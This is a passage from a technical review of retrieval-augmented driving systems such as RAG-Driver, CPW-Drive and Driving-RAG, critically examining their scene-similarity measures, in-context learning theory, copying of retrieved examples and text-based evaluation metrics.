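None of the three numbers depends on a traffic light. If VLADriver-RAG's Graph-DTW used only these, the distance between the red and green scenes would be zero whenever the vehicles moved the same way, and training would push their embeddings together even though the graph has a node for the light. If the features included the light's state, training would push the embeddings apart. Zhao and colleagues' criticism of visual matching is sound, but their solution to the traffic-light case is hard to check because they don't specify which features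 they used.

Training also rewards the network for producing embeddings from which a decoder can rebuild the graph's links, which may help distinguish red lights from green. If the system links a red light to the car as an active constraint and a green light only as part of the surroundings, the embedding has to preserve that difference. This assumes that the car reads the light correctly. In operation, a perception network builds the graph from camera features, and if it mistakes red for green, the search will return close matches to a scene with a green light.

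The reason for training a network at all is speed. In *VistaScenario*, comparing two scenes with Graph-DTW took between 0.036 and 0.078 seconds. VLADriver-RAG's memory holds 800,000 scenes, so a full search at that rate would last between 8 and 17 hours. The network learns to place embeddings at about the right distances instead, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \text{average over pairs of } \left(\lVert S_k - S_l \rVert - d_{kl}\right)^2$$

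where $S_k$ and $S_l$ are the embeddings of two scenes and $d_{kl}$ is their Graph-DTW distance, computed in advance. If that distance is 2.0 and the embeddings are 2.5 apart, the pair adds a penalty of 0.25. After training, the system computes one embedding for the present scene and compares it with the stored ones.

In closed-loop tests, VLADriver-RAG had a driving score of 89.12 with graph search and 86.65 with visual search. A version trained without the Graph-DTW target scored 88.92, so most of the advantage seems to come from using graphs rather than from measuring the distance between them with Graph-DTW.

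Chang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Driving-RAG*, had earlier trained a very similar network on the same distance, but their search differs before and after the comparison. The system first sorts scenes by type of interaction, so a car joining a motorway gets examples only from comparable interactions. It also generates possible trajectories for the car, usually three to six, and searches for past scenes that resemble each one. Afterwards it checks the relations between vehicles and lanes in the results and removes any scene whose relations don't match, even if its embedding is close.

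As a control in the same study, Chang and colleagues gave the language model randomly chosen scenes. They measured how far the planned path strayed on average from the human driver's over three seconds. At an intersection, the error was 2.02 metres without examples, 1.80 with random ones and 1.58 with similar ones. On a motorway with slip roads, it was 4.94, 2.28 and 1.83 metres. Random examples therefore produced about half as much improvement as similar ones at the intersection and more than four fifths as much on the motorway. Any sample of human driving may show the model roughly how fast people go, which was much of what it lacked on the motorway. Removing mismatched scenes reduced the errors a little further, to 1.47 metres at the intersection and 1.74 on the motorway.

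### Positions and speeds compared directly

CPW-Drive needs no trained network to compare scenes. Bi and colleagues borrowed an idea from the study of materials, where researchers compare arrangements of atoms by blurring each atom and measuring how much the blurs overlap. Their version, *Physics-aware Spatial Similarity Retrieval* (PSSR), does this with vehicles. It places one scene on top of the other, with the system's own car at the same point in both, and gives each pair of surrounding vehicles a score:

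$$k = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{\Delta x}{2\sigma_x}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\Delta y}{2\sigma_y}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the distance between the two vehicles along the road, and $\Delta y$ is the distance across it. Two vehicles in the same place score 1. Bi and colleagues set $\sigma_x$ to 5 metres. They set $\sigma_y$ to about 1.15 metres so that a sideways shift of one 3.5-metre lane reduces the score to 0.10.

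For whole scenes $X$ and $Y$, PSSR adds up the scores for all pairs of vehicles to get $S(X,Y)$, then scales the result so that identical scenes score 1:

$$K^0(X,Y) = \frac{S(X,Y)}{\sqrt{S(X,X)\,S(Y,Y)}}$$

It does this once for the current positions and once for the positions expected a second later if every vehicle keeps its speed. The final similarity is a weighted average:

$$K = 0.7\,K_{\text{current}} + 0.3\,K_{\text{one second later}}$$

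In an example reference scene, one other car is 20 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at the same speed as the system's own car. In the comparison scene, the other car is also 20 metres ahead, but the gap is closing at 15 metres per second. Because each scene has only one other vehicle, the scaling has no effect and $K^0$ equals $k$. The current positions are identical, so they score 1. One second later, the gap is still 20 metres in the reference scene but 5 metres in the comparison scene. The 15-metre difference scores exp(−225/100), or about 0.105. The final similarity is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.105, or about 0.73.

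In another scene, the car is 20 metres ahead and moving at the same speed as the system's own car, but one lane over. The scene scores 0.10 both now and a second later, so the final similarity is 0.10. The table adds two more scenes.

| Scene compared with the reference | Now | One second later | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m ahead, closing at 15 m/s | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 20 m ahead, closing at 30 m/s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
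| 30 m ahead, same speed | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 20 m ahead, same speed, one lane over | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A driver would order these scenes differently. Under PSSR, the first scene, where the cars will collide in 1.3 seconds unless someone acts, is a much closer match to ordinary following than the last, where the road ahead is clear.

The main cause is the weight of 0.7 on current positions, which gives any two scenes with the same layout a similarity of at least 0.7, whatever the speeds. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the calculation puts the other car 10 metres behind the system's own car after one second, as if it had driven straight through it, and the similarity drops by only another 0.03. Bi and colleagues chose the weights by judgement because they had too few samples to tune them. Different weights would narrow the gap but couldn't reverse the order, because the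 closing car scores slightly more than 0.10 even on the later positions alone.

The steep penalty for another car being in a different lane makes sense, because its lane affects the driver's options. PSSR's weak point is speed, which it treats only as a shift in position. Closing at 15 metres per second therefore lowers similarity as much as moving the other car about 5.6 metres further up the road.

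A similarity of 0.73 is high enough to matter in practice. For a scene with one car 42.73 metres ahead in the same lane and another 4.20 metres ahead in the left lane, Bi and colleagues show one of the three cases that PSSR retrieved. In that case, the corresponding cars are 42.75 and 9.85 metres ahead, and there is a third car in the right lane. If the distances are measured along the road and the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the formula gives the two scenes a similarity of about 0.68.

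The formula is also symmetric, so it can fail in the more dangerous direction. A car closing fast on slow traffic could retrieve a case of ordinary following, where the recorded decision was to carry on unchanged.

The risk features from *VistaScenario* would reverse the order. If the system's own car is travelling at 25 metres per second, the closing car's three numbers differ from the reference car's by about 26, while those of the car one lane over differ by about 0.02. The graph's lane links would increase the second difference, but probably not enough to change the ranking.

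PSSR also leaves out the speed of the system's own car, except to calculate relative speeds. It therefore gives a similarity of 1 to two scenes in which the car follows 20 metres behind another, one at 30 km/h and the other at 120 km/h, even though the gap is 2.4 seconds in the first and 0.6 seconds in the second.

The formula also leaves out traffic lights, so a red-light scene and a green-light scene count as identical if their vehicles have the same positions and speeds. The movement of other vehicles usually gives some indication of the light's colour, but it may not lower the similarity much. Suppose the system's own car approaches at 10 metres per second with one vehicle 20 metres ahead. If that vehicle is standing at the red light in one scene and driving through at 10 metres per second in the other, the similarity is 0.81, which is still a close match. Bi and colleagues tested the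 method on simulated motorways, where leaving out traffic lights does no harm, but a system for city streets would need more than this formula.

### When nothing in the memory fits

All of these measures rank stored scenes, so even a poor match can come first. RAG-Driver always retrieves two scenes, VLADriver-RAG ten and CPW-Drive three, and DiLu also retrieves a fixed number. In CPW-Drive, a stored scene with one car 60 metres ahead has a similarity of about one ten-millionth to a scene with one car 20 metres ahead. If that stored scene ranked in the top three, the language model would still receive it as a historically similar case.

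CPW-Drive skips retrieval when there are no other vehicles nearby, because the formula would divide by zero.

Driving-RAG has a more deliberate safeguard. If the nearest stored scene is farther away than a set limit, the system treats the memory as unsuitable and adds the present scene to it. Chang and colleagues argue that a system should discard unsuitable examples because they can confuse the language model, but their published step for this case only stores the new scene. The check on relations between vehicles and lanes does remove examples, and can leave fewer than the number requested or, in principle, none. Driving-RAG therefore comes closest of these systems to leaving its memory unused when no stored scene is suitable.

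A more recent design makes the search optional. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), a teacher model decides step by step whether to consult recent memory, look up older driving cases or use other tools. It is instructed to retrieve older cases when they would help with planning or a safety judgement. This avoids needless searches, but the model chooses before it has any results, so its choice can't take into account whether the memory holds a good match. The teacher also has access to the correct answer when it decides, which no system has on the road.

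A minimum similarity would be easy to add to any of the other systems, but it would have the same faults as the similarity measure it relies on. With PSSR, a minimum of 0.7 would admit the car closing at 15 metres per second and reject the case that Bi and colleagues present as a good example. With image embeddings, a minimum low enough to accept another junction with a red light would almost certainly accept the same junction with a green one. A separate check on the light's colour, like Driving-RAG's checks on vehicles and lanes, would catch that mismatch, provided the system had recorded the colour.

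## What a retrieved example does to the model's answer

Suppose the search goes well, and the prompt for the slowing car includes a past scene in which a driver stopped "because traffic has stopped in front". The example can help in three ways. It can show that the answer should be one short sentence starting with "because". It can supply an answer that the model copies regardless of what the present video shows. Or it can support an analogy, in which the model connects the old reason with the queue in the old video and checks the present video for a queue.

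If traffic really has stopped, all three lead to the same sentence. They differ when the example is a poor match. If the car is in fact slowing for a pedestrian, a model that takes only the format from the example can still write "because a pedestrian is crossing", while a model that copies will write that traffic has stopped. A model that draws an analogy should find no queue and give the example less weight.

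### Format, and a model with no practice in using examples

Format alone can't explain most of RAG-Driver's gain on US roads. The version without retrieved examples had already learned the format in training, but its justifications scored little more than half as high as those of the version given two examples.

Format may matter more for the London footage. The action explanations scored 5.7 on CIDEr without examples and 48.9 with two US examples. METEOR, which is less strict about exact wording, rose only from 21.6 to 27.5. This suggests that the examples did much to keep the model's phrasing regular on unfamiliar footage.

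Yuan and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what depends on it. They left the examples out of training and added them only at test time. With both search methods, the model then produced random strings and wrote non-numeric text where a speed belonged.

This seems odd, because every example contains a correctly formatted answer, and a model that could pick up a format from its prompt should have copied it. A likely cause is that training hadn't prepared the model for the length and layout of a prompt with three videos. It is also unclear how much driving data the model had seen. The results table lists it as trained without examples, but the discussion calls it "pre-trained", which could mean that it had no training on driving data at all.

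RAG-Driver learned to use examples through changes to its weights during training, so a developer can't expect a model of this kind to work with a memory of scenes simply attached to it. But the ablation doesn't show what the model learned to do with the examples, and it could have learned to copy them.

### The implicit-gradient argument

Yuan and colleagues argue mathematically that examples in a prompt act like one step of *gradient descent*, the usual way of training a network, except that the change is temporary. In each step, a program measures the error on some training data and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The idea comes from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* by Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022). Yuan and colleagues describe it as proved there, but Dai and colleagues say only that it is reasonable to understand in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

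The argument concerns *attention*, the operation by which a language model combines information from the tokens it has read. For the token it is working on, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, $q$. Each token it can draw on has a key, $k_i$, and a value, $v_i$. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output is

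$$\text{output} = \sum_i \text{softmax}_i(k \cdot q)\; v_i$$

*Softmax* turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. Without it, the match $k_i \cdot q$ itself becomes the weight, and the sum splits in two:

$$\text{output} = \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{present scene}} v_i\,k_i^{T}\Big)}_{W_{\text{ZSL}}} q \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{examples}} v_j\,k_j^{T}\Big)}_{\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}} q$$

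$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ (for zero-shot learning, or answering without examples) depends only on the present scene, and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ only on the examples. Now take a simple network layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W_0$. After a step of gradient descent on training inputs $x_j$, its output is

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_j e_j\,x_j^{T}$$

where $e_j$ is an error signal, which gives the direction and size of the correction for $x_j$. The two expressions have the same form. The examples' keys stand where the training inputs were, and their values stand where the error signals were.

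To see the split, let the query be (1, 0) and each value a single number. The present scene has one token, with key (1, 0) and value 2, so it contributes 2 × 1 = 2. The example has one token, with key (0.8, 0.6) and value 5, so it contributes 5 × 0.8 = 4. The output is the sum, 6. We get the same output if we delete the example and add its "update", 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), to the present scene's weights of (2, 0). The new weights are (6, 3), and their dot product with the query is 6.

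The algebra is correct, but it describes a real model only if several further assumptions hold. Dai and colleagues removed the softmax "for ease of qualitative analysis", but Vicuna has one, and including it in the small calculation changes the output from 6 to about 3.35. Softmax also makes the present scene's contribution depend on the examples, while the derivation treats that contribution as fixed. Without the example, the present token has a weight of one and contributes 2. Adding the example lowers that weight to 0.55 and the contribution to 1.10, because the weights must add up to one. Yuan and colleagues cite research on image networks designed without softmax, but this doesn't show that softmax can be removed from a network trained with it.

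The derivation also covers only one attention operation in one layer, but Vicuna has 32 layers. From the second layer on, the tokens of the present scene already carry information from the examples, so no term depends on the present scene alone. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) also object, in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, that information flows differently in the two processes. When a model reads examples, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas in gradient descent the change to a layer also depends on later layers, because the program works backwards from the error at the output.

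The weakest step is probably the inference that two processes do the same thing because their equations have the same form. An error signal comes from comparing a prediction with the right answer, whereas an example's value is whatever the network computes from its token. The algebra doesn't ensure that this value improves the answer, and an "update" that ruins the output also fits the formula. The same equations hold for a network with random weights and for the model in the ablation, which wrote random strings when it received examples.

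Dai and colleagues also tested their algebraic argument by comparing examples in the prompt with fine-tuning, using two language models and six text-classification tasks. Examples corrected about 86% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger. But any method that gets nearly every answer right will also correct most of the answers that another method corrects. On one sentiment task, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 73.9% with fine-tuning and to 92.7% with examples, a difference that is hard to explain if the two are the same process.

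They also measured whether examples and fine-tuning change the model's internal numbers in the same direction. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The averages were 0.19 and 0.23, against roughly zero for random changes. Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in this score. It rescales the numbers before comparing them, so two random changes can score 0.25 if they are large enough. With a corrected score, untrained networks, which can't learn from examples, scored about the same as the trained one (0.09 against 0.05 on the same sentiment task). Their corrected comparison of attention weights gave more mixed results, and the trained network scored much higher on one task.

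Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that standard gradient descent averages over its training examples, so their order makes no difference, while a language model's answer can change with the order of the examples in its prompt. The objection is weaker against Dai and colleagues, who fine-tuned on one example at a time in the order of the prompt. It applies directly to Yuan and colleagues' formula, which adds up the examples' contributions. Yuan and colleagues could easily test whether order matters by swapping the two retrieved scenes, but they don't report doing so.

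A narrower claim has better support. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows that a single attention layer without softmax can carry out one step of gradient descent, and presents evidence that trained networks do this. Shen and colleagues reply that this kind of research uses networks trained specifically to learn from examples, which ordinary language models are not, and that the construction needs more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero. RAG-Driver falls between the two kinds of network, because it is a language model whose later training included examples. Researchers disagree about the method even for simple regression problems. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the networks learn a different method, which converges faster than gradient descent.

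Even if the argument were sound, we couldn't use it to distinguish copying from analogy. A gradient step on an example makes that example's answer more probable. If the answer is "because traffic has stopped in front", both the gradient step and copying would make those exact words more likely.

### How much models copy

During RAG-Driver's training, copying a retrieved example is likely to produce the right answer, because the examples are scenes chosen for having descriptions that match the current scene's. In the prompt printed in the paper, the expected sentences are the same as the retrieved ones. If most prompts are like this, the model can get many training answers right by repeating an example. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the retrieved and expected sentences match.

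In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) measured how often IDEFICS, an open model with nine billion weights that reads images and text, copied answers from the examples in its prompt. They placed the most similar examples last. For image captions, the output exactly matched the last example's caption 24% of the time with four examples and 4% with 32. For questions about images, the rate was 12%, leaving out yes/no answers. Exact copies were extremely rare with randomly chosen examples. When they reversed the order, the model copied the last example less often, but still more often than it copied the most similar one.

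They also compared the model with a weighted vote that needs no language model. Each example's answer gets a weight of $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the example's similarity to the present case, and the answer with the highest total weight wins. If one driving scene has a similarity of 0.9 and gives traffic as the reason, and another has 0.8 and gives a red light, the weights are 2.46 and 2.23, so traffic wins. With only two examples, as in RAG-Driver, a vote would always return the nearest scene's text.

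In image classification, IDEFICS with retrieved examples did no better than the vote. In captioning and question answering, the vote did worse than IDEFICS, even when IDEFICS was given random examples. Driving justifications are free-form sentences like captions, but they are far more repetitive, so the vote might do better on them.

In free text, Bertini Baldassini and colleagues found "soft copying", in which the output stays close to a retrieved answer without repeating it exactly. Scores rose substantially when they used the correct answer to pick examples with similar answers. Replacing the retrieved examples' pictures with random ones made little difference, but replacing their answers lowered the scores significantly. An analogy needs both the old picture and the old answer, but this model seems to have used mainly the answer.

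Other researchers found the same imbalance. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023) reports that the pictures in examples have minimal influence on the answer, although they help in choosing which examples to use. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, studied seven models on captioning and found that the models attended mainly to the text. If RAG-Driver works the same way, the old videos take up more than half of each example's space in the prompt but contribute almost nothing to the answer.

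Newer general-purpose models don't seem to use examples well by default, though RAG-Driver may differ because its training included retrieved examples. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 3 to 72 billion weights, as well as Google's Gemini 2.0, and added written reasoning to each example, much as RAG-Driver adds a justification. The number of examples, the method of choosing them and the quality of the reasoning all made little difference. On one set of questions, one model answered 82.5% correctly with one worked example and 81.1% with eight.

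Huang and colleagues also gave two older models examples from a different dataset, which is roughly RAG-Driver's situation in London. Accuracy rose little or not at all, and it was higher with random examples than with retrieved ones. Some errors were only in format, such as a correct two-word answer when only one-word answers were accepted. RAG-Driver did gain from US examples in London, perhaps because it had been trained to use them.

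The best evidence that models do more than copy examples comes from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The study used images that contradict what a model has learned to expect, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Where possible, the examples covered the candidate answers evenly, so a majority vote would not favour any of them. With 16 examples, the largest model tested (235 billion weights) improved by 27.2 percentage points on these images but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only shown the model the answer format, the two gains should have been similar.

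Models with four and eight billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the contradictory images. Shuffling the examples' answers also made little difference to small models, which suggests that they used the examples mainly for their format. RAG-Driver's seven-billion-parameter model is in this size range, though its special training makes the comparison uncertain.

The two methods also choose examples differently. Wang and colleagues included examples with different answers, so that only the picture could show which answer was right. RAG-Driver's two examples will often have the same answer. Showing the same junction once with a red light and once with a green light would demonstrate that the light matters, but a search for matching descriptions is designed to avoid such a pair.

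### Tests that would tell copying from analogy

Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing the examples and leaving the present scene alone.

| Test | If the model takes only the format | If it copies | If it draws an analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the nearest example's text unchanged, without the language model | This text scores well below the model | It scores about the same as the model | It scores below the model, mainly where the match is poor |
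| Use random examples | Little change | Wrong reasons from the examples appear in the answers | The score falls towards the level without examples |
| Give each example another scene's justification | Little change | The wrong reasons appear in the answers | The old reason no longer fits the old video, so the model relies more on the present one |
| Remove one example | Little change | The answer changes if it came from that example | Little change if the other example supports the same reason |

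Yuan and colleagues report only a version of the last test. With one example instead of two, the action score fell from 260.9 to 257.2 and the justification score from 109.1 to 99.3. The first example therefore accounted for about 90% of the total gain for actions and 80% for justifications. These scores are averages over all the test scenes, so they don't show whether removing a particular example changes a particular sentence. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of different numbers of examples in SafeAuto has the same limitation.

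Chang and colleagues used random examples in Driving-RAG, but they measured the planned path instead of an explanation. Random scenes gave most of the improvement on the motorway, so the similarity of the examples probably mattered little there.

The most important comparison missing from the RAG-Driver paper is with a baseline that returns the nearest scene's text as its answer. This would also be the easiest test to run, because it needs no training and no language model. The baseline might score well, since reasons borrowed from other videos did fairly well in Kim and colleagues' comparison of annotators.

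The most informative scenes are those where the retrieved reason is wrong. If the nearest example's reason fits the present scene in 70 of 100 test scenes, a model that copies it gets 70 right. A model that ignores the examples but happens to be 70% accurate also gets 70 right, so average accuracy over all 100 scenes doesn't distinguish the two. On the 30 scenes where the reason doesn't fit, the copying model gets none right. A model that draws analogies should get some of those right and should also do better on the other 70 than it would without examples.

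### Citing a scene that the model did not use

A developer might want to show passengers the retrieved scene as the source of the explanation, much as text-based retrieval systems cite documents. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause it. They use the term post-rationalisation for citations that are correct but unfaithful, as when a model has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then retrieves a document that agrees.

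Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a language model with 104 billion weights that Cohere had trained to cite sources in its answers. They first had it answer questions using five retrieved documents. Then they took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked again. This document contained the phrase but no supporting facts, so if the model cited it, they treated that as a sign of post-rationalisation.

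When the altered document was a random one, the model cited it for the phrase in 12% of the cases where the phrase appeared again in the answer. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates apply only to altered documents, although the paper's abstract reads as if up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. The test also assumes that adding the phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge they didn't check. Still, the test shows that a model trained to cite its sources will often cite a document merely because it contains the right words.

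RAG-Driver would have the same problem if it presented its retrieved scenes as sources. Their descriptions would usually seem to support the explanation, even if the model would have written the same explanation without them. A developer could check this by changing the reason given in a retrieved example from stopped traffic to a red light. If the model's explanation stays the same, that reason probably had little influence on it.

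A retrieved scene that shaped the model's explanation may not have affected the driving. Retrieved examples greatly improved RAG-Driver's justifications but didn't reduce its average speed error. Individual predictions may have changed in ways the average doesn't show, but this evidence gives little basis for telling a passenger that the car slowed down because of what happened in the earlier scene.

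## Whether the explanations are accurate

An explanation can be true whether the model worked it out from the video or copied it from an example. To check it, someone has to compare it with the recording. For "the car stops because the traffic light is red", they would look at whether the car stopped, whether there was a light, whether it was red and whether it applied to the car's lane.

Yuan and colleagues used a method that takes less work and is standard for BDD-X. They compared the model's sentences with those a viewer had written for the same clip. This measures similarity to one person's wording, so a true explanation can score lower for using other words or giving another true reason. For example, a car that stops behind a queue at a red light is stopping for both the queue and the light, and the viewer may have mentioned only one.

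### What the text scores count

*BLEU-4* comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the model's words also occur in the reference sentence, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \text{BP} \times \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the model's $n$-word runs that match, and BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "because the traffic light is red" and the model writes "because the traffic light is green". Five of its six words match, as do four of its five two-word runs, three of its four three-word runs and two of its three four-word runs. The product is 1/3, and its fourth root is about 0.76. The answer "because of the red light" is true, but it scores zero because it shares no two-word run with the reference.

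*METEOR* matches single words, and can also match synonyms and words with the same stem. It then takes off marks if the matches are scattered. In its original form from 2005, the score is

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's words that match, $R$ is the share of the reference's words that match, $m$ is the number of matches and $c$ is the number of unbroken stretches they form.

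| Answer | True? | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| because the traffic light is green | No | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| because the light is red | Yes | 0 | 0.82 |
| because of the red light | Yes | 0 | 0.34 |

The false answer scores higher on both measures. The second answer scores zero on BLEU-4 only because leaving out "traffic" breaks every run of four words. In practice, researchers pool BLEU's counts over a whole test set, so one zero doesn't ruin the total. But a wrong colour still lowers the score no more than any other wrong word in the same place.

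*CIDEr* compares runs of one to four words as well, but gives each run a TF-IDF weight, so rare phrases count for more than common ones:

$$\text{CIDEr} = \frac{10}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \cos\left(g_n(\text{answer}),\, g_n(\text{reference})\right)$$

The list $g_n$ contains the weight of every $n$-word run in a sentence. The usual software also penalises differences in length. Papers normally multiply the result by 100, so an exact copy of the reference scores 1,000. "Because of the red light" can't score more than 250, because three of the four terms are zero.

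### How well the scores follow human judgement

*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the self-driving company Wayve, tested these measures against people's ratings, using 500 questions about 100 short driving videos, with two reference answers to each question. One reference answer was "The traffic lights are showing green", and a model's answer that wrongly said "red" instead of "green" scored 329 on CIDEr. Another question asked how many cars were driving in the same direction. The reference answer was "None", and a model's correct answer, "There are no cars driving in my direction", scored 0.11.

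The measures look better when applied to whole systems. Marcu and colleagues had people rate the answers of 15 models and two groups of human labellers, then correlated each system's average rating with its text scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together along a straight line. The correlation was 0.88 for both BLEU and CIDEr, and 0.89 for METEOR.

Those figures are high largely because they include the human labellers, whose answers scored far above every model's on all the measures. For the 15 models alone, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.77 between CIDEr and human ratings. This falls to about 0.53 without the one model that had no training on driving questions. CIDEr also misranks some models by a wide margin. One model scored 60.4 on CIDEr and had a human rating of 0.37 out of 1, while another scored only 50.5 on CIDEr but had a rating of 0.51.

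CIDEr can therefore be used to distinguish a very poor model from a decent one, but a score a few points higher is weak evidence that a model's answers are more often true. The sentences in BDD-X are more repetitive than those in LingoQA, so the exact correlations may not hold for BDD-X.

Marcu and colleagues' own measure, Lingo-Judge, is a small language model trained on human verdicts. It estimates the probability that a model's answer is correct, given the question and a reference answer. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.99, and about 0.97 for the 15 models alone. But it doesn't use the video, and it does worse on unfamiliar styles of answer. For example, people rated the long answers of one model, FUYU, at 17.7%, while Lingo-Judge rated them at 45.4%.

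A general-purpose model can also judge the answers. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's, although it too made mistakes about colours. In one case, the answer gave the wrong colours for the traffic lights, but GPT-4 still credited it with having "accurately stated its colour".

### RAG-Driver's scores on US roads

Yuan and colleagues compared RAG-Driver with two earlier systems that don't retrieve past scenes, ADAPT and DriveGPT4, on 2,123 test items from BDD-X. ADAPT is a video network with separate branches for text and control. DriveGPT4 is a multimodal language model about the same size as RAG-Driver. Its developers used ChatGPT to turn BDD-X into training conversations (*DriveGPT4*, 2023). BLEU-4 and METEOR scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

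| System | Action BLEU-4 | Action CIDEr | Justification BLEU-4 | Justification CIDEr | Justification METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 34.6 | 247.5 | 11.4 | 102.6 | 15.2 |
| DriveGPT4 | 30.0 | 214.0 | 9.4 | 102.7 | 14.6 |
| RAG-Driver | 34.3 | 260.8 | 11.1 | 109.1 | 14.8 |
| RAG-Driver without examples | 29.8 | 222.1 | 5.9 | 58.9 | not reported |

RAG-Driver scores higher than DriveGPT4 on every measure in the table. Its justifications score 6.5 points higher than ADAPT's on CIDEr, but slightly lower on BLEU-4 and METEOR. CIDEr is the measure most similar to the retriever's training, since both weight words by TF-IDF, so the lead over ADAPT may reflect better matching of vocabulary more than better reasons.

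The gain from adding examples is much larger, from 58.9 to 109.1. However, DriveGPT4 scores 102.7 without retrieval, so the model with examples beats it by only 6.4 points, about 13% of the 50.2-point gain.

The model without examples was a weak starting point. It scored 58.9, lower than the 69.5 that Yuan and colleagues list for the attention-based network Kim and colleagues published in 2018. Examples helped this model a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show what they would add to a model that already explains as well as ADAPT, because nobody added them to ADAPT or DriveGPT4. A stronger model may already have learned the phrases that this one takes from the examples. SafeAuto, a later retrieval system by Zhang and colleagues, scored 96.0 for justifications, lower than ADAPT and DriveGPT4, which don't use retrieval. That is some reason for caution about how much retrieval would help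 a strong model.

These scores are also oddly high. All three systems score higher than the 97.49 that Kim and colleagues' annotators scored against each other. The comparison is rough because the clips differ and the word weights may too. But the systems probably score higher because they have learned the dataset's most common ways of phrasing a reason, which individual annotators depart from more often, rather than because they explain driving better than people do.

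### The London test

The strongest claim for retrieval is that it helps in places the model has never seen. Yuan and colleagues tested this on Spoken-SAX, the 58 London question-and-answer pairs, with the model retrieving from the US memory.

| System | Justification BLEU-3 | Justification CIDEr | Justification METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.1 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| RAG-Driver without examples | 2.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
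| RAG-Driver | 5.6 | 17.1 | 14.6 |

With examples, the CIDEr score is more than three times as high as without them and about twice ADAPT's. The order is the same on all three measures. This is a better result for retrieval than the one on US roads, where RAG-Driver scored higher than ADAPT on some measures but not others.

RAG-Driver's London score of 17.1 is still very low, about a sixth of its US score. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, randomly paired US justifications scored higher, at 28.39, although their writers had the same instructions and were describing the same kind of road. Yuan and colleagues switched from BLEU-4 to BLEU-3 for the London justifications, probably because so few runs of four words matched.

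A low score here doesn't mean that the explanations are mostly false, because a correct explanation can share almost no wording with the instructor's. For example, a British instructor might say "giving way to the oncoming vehicle" where the model writes "because there is a car coming". For the same reason, a rise from 4.7 to 17.1 doesn't show that more of the explanations are true.

The small sample also makes the CIDEr gain less reliable. CIDEr is an average over the test items, and an exact copy of a reference scores 1,000, so a single exact match among 58 items would add about 17 points, more than the entire 12.4-point gain from examples. On the BDD-X test set, one exact match adds less than half a point. The gains on the other two measures make it unlikely that a single sentence explains the whole improvement, but a few could account for much of it. Yuan and colleagues give no margin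 of error for these scores.

### The stop sign that was not there

In one of the clips that Yuan and colleagues chose to print, RAG-Driver's explanation for the car slowing down is a stop sign that does not exist. The explanation is plausible because cars often slow down for stop signs.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that a small model trained on limited data learns misleading associations, such as one between slowing down and stop signs. They suggest using a larger model and a more balanced dataset, and checking statements as the car drives. They also argue that retrieval has already made such errors less common, and cite the higher text scores as evidence. But those scores can't support this. If the annotator wrote "because there is a stop sign ahead" and the model instead mentions a traffic light that isn't there, the two or three changed words lower the score only slightly.

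Retrieval could plausibly reduce how often explanations mention objects that aren't in the scene. If the two nearest scenes both involve a queue of cars, their justifications make "traffic" a more likely next word and "stop sign" a less likely one. This could partly offset a model's tendency to cite stop signs too often.

Retrieval could also cause the model to mention a stop sign that isn't there. If the nearest scene shows a car slowing for a stop sign on a similar street, the prompt will include that scene's justification, and the model may copy the words "stop sign" from it. Small details such as a sign or the colour of a traffic light probably have little effect on the search, so two streets can match closely even if only one has a sign. The risk should be greater when a car in London retrieves scenes recorded in the US, because stop signs are common at US junctions and rare at British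 ones.

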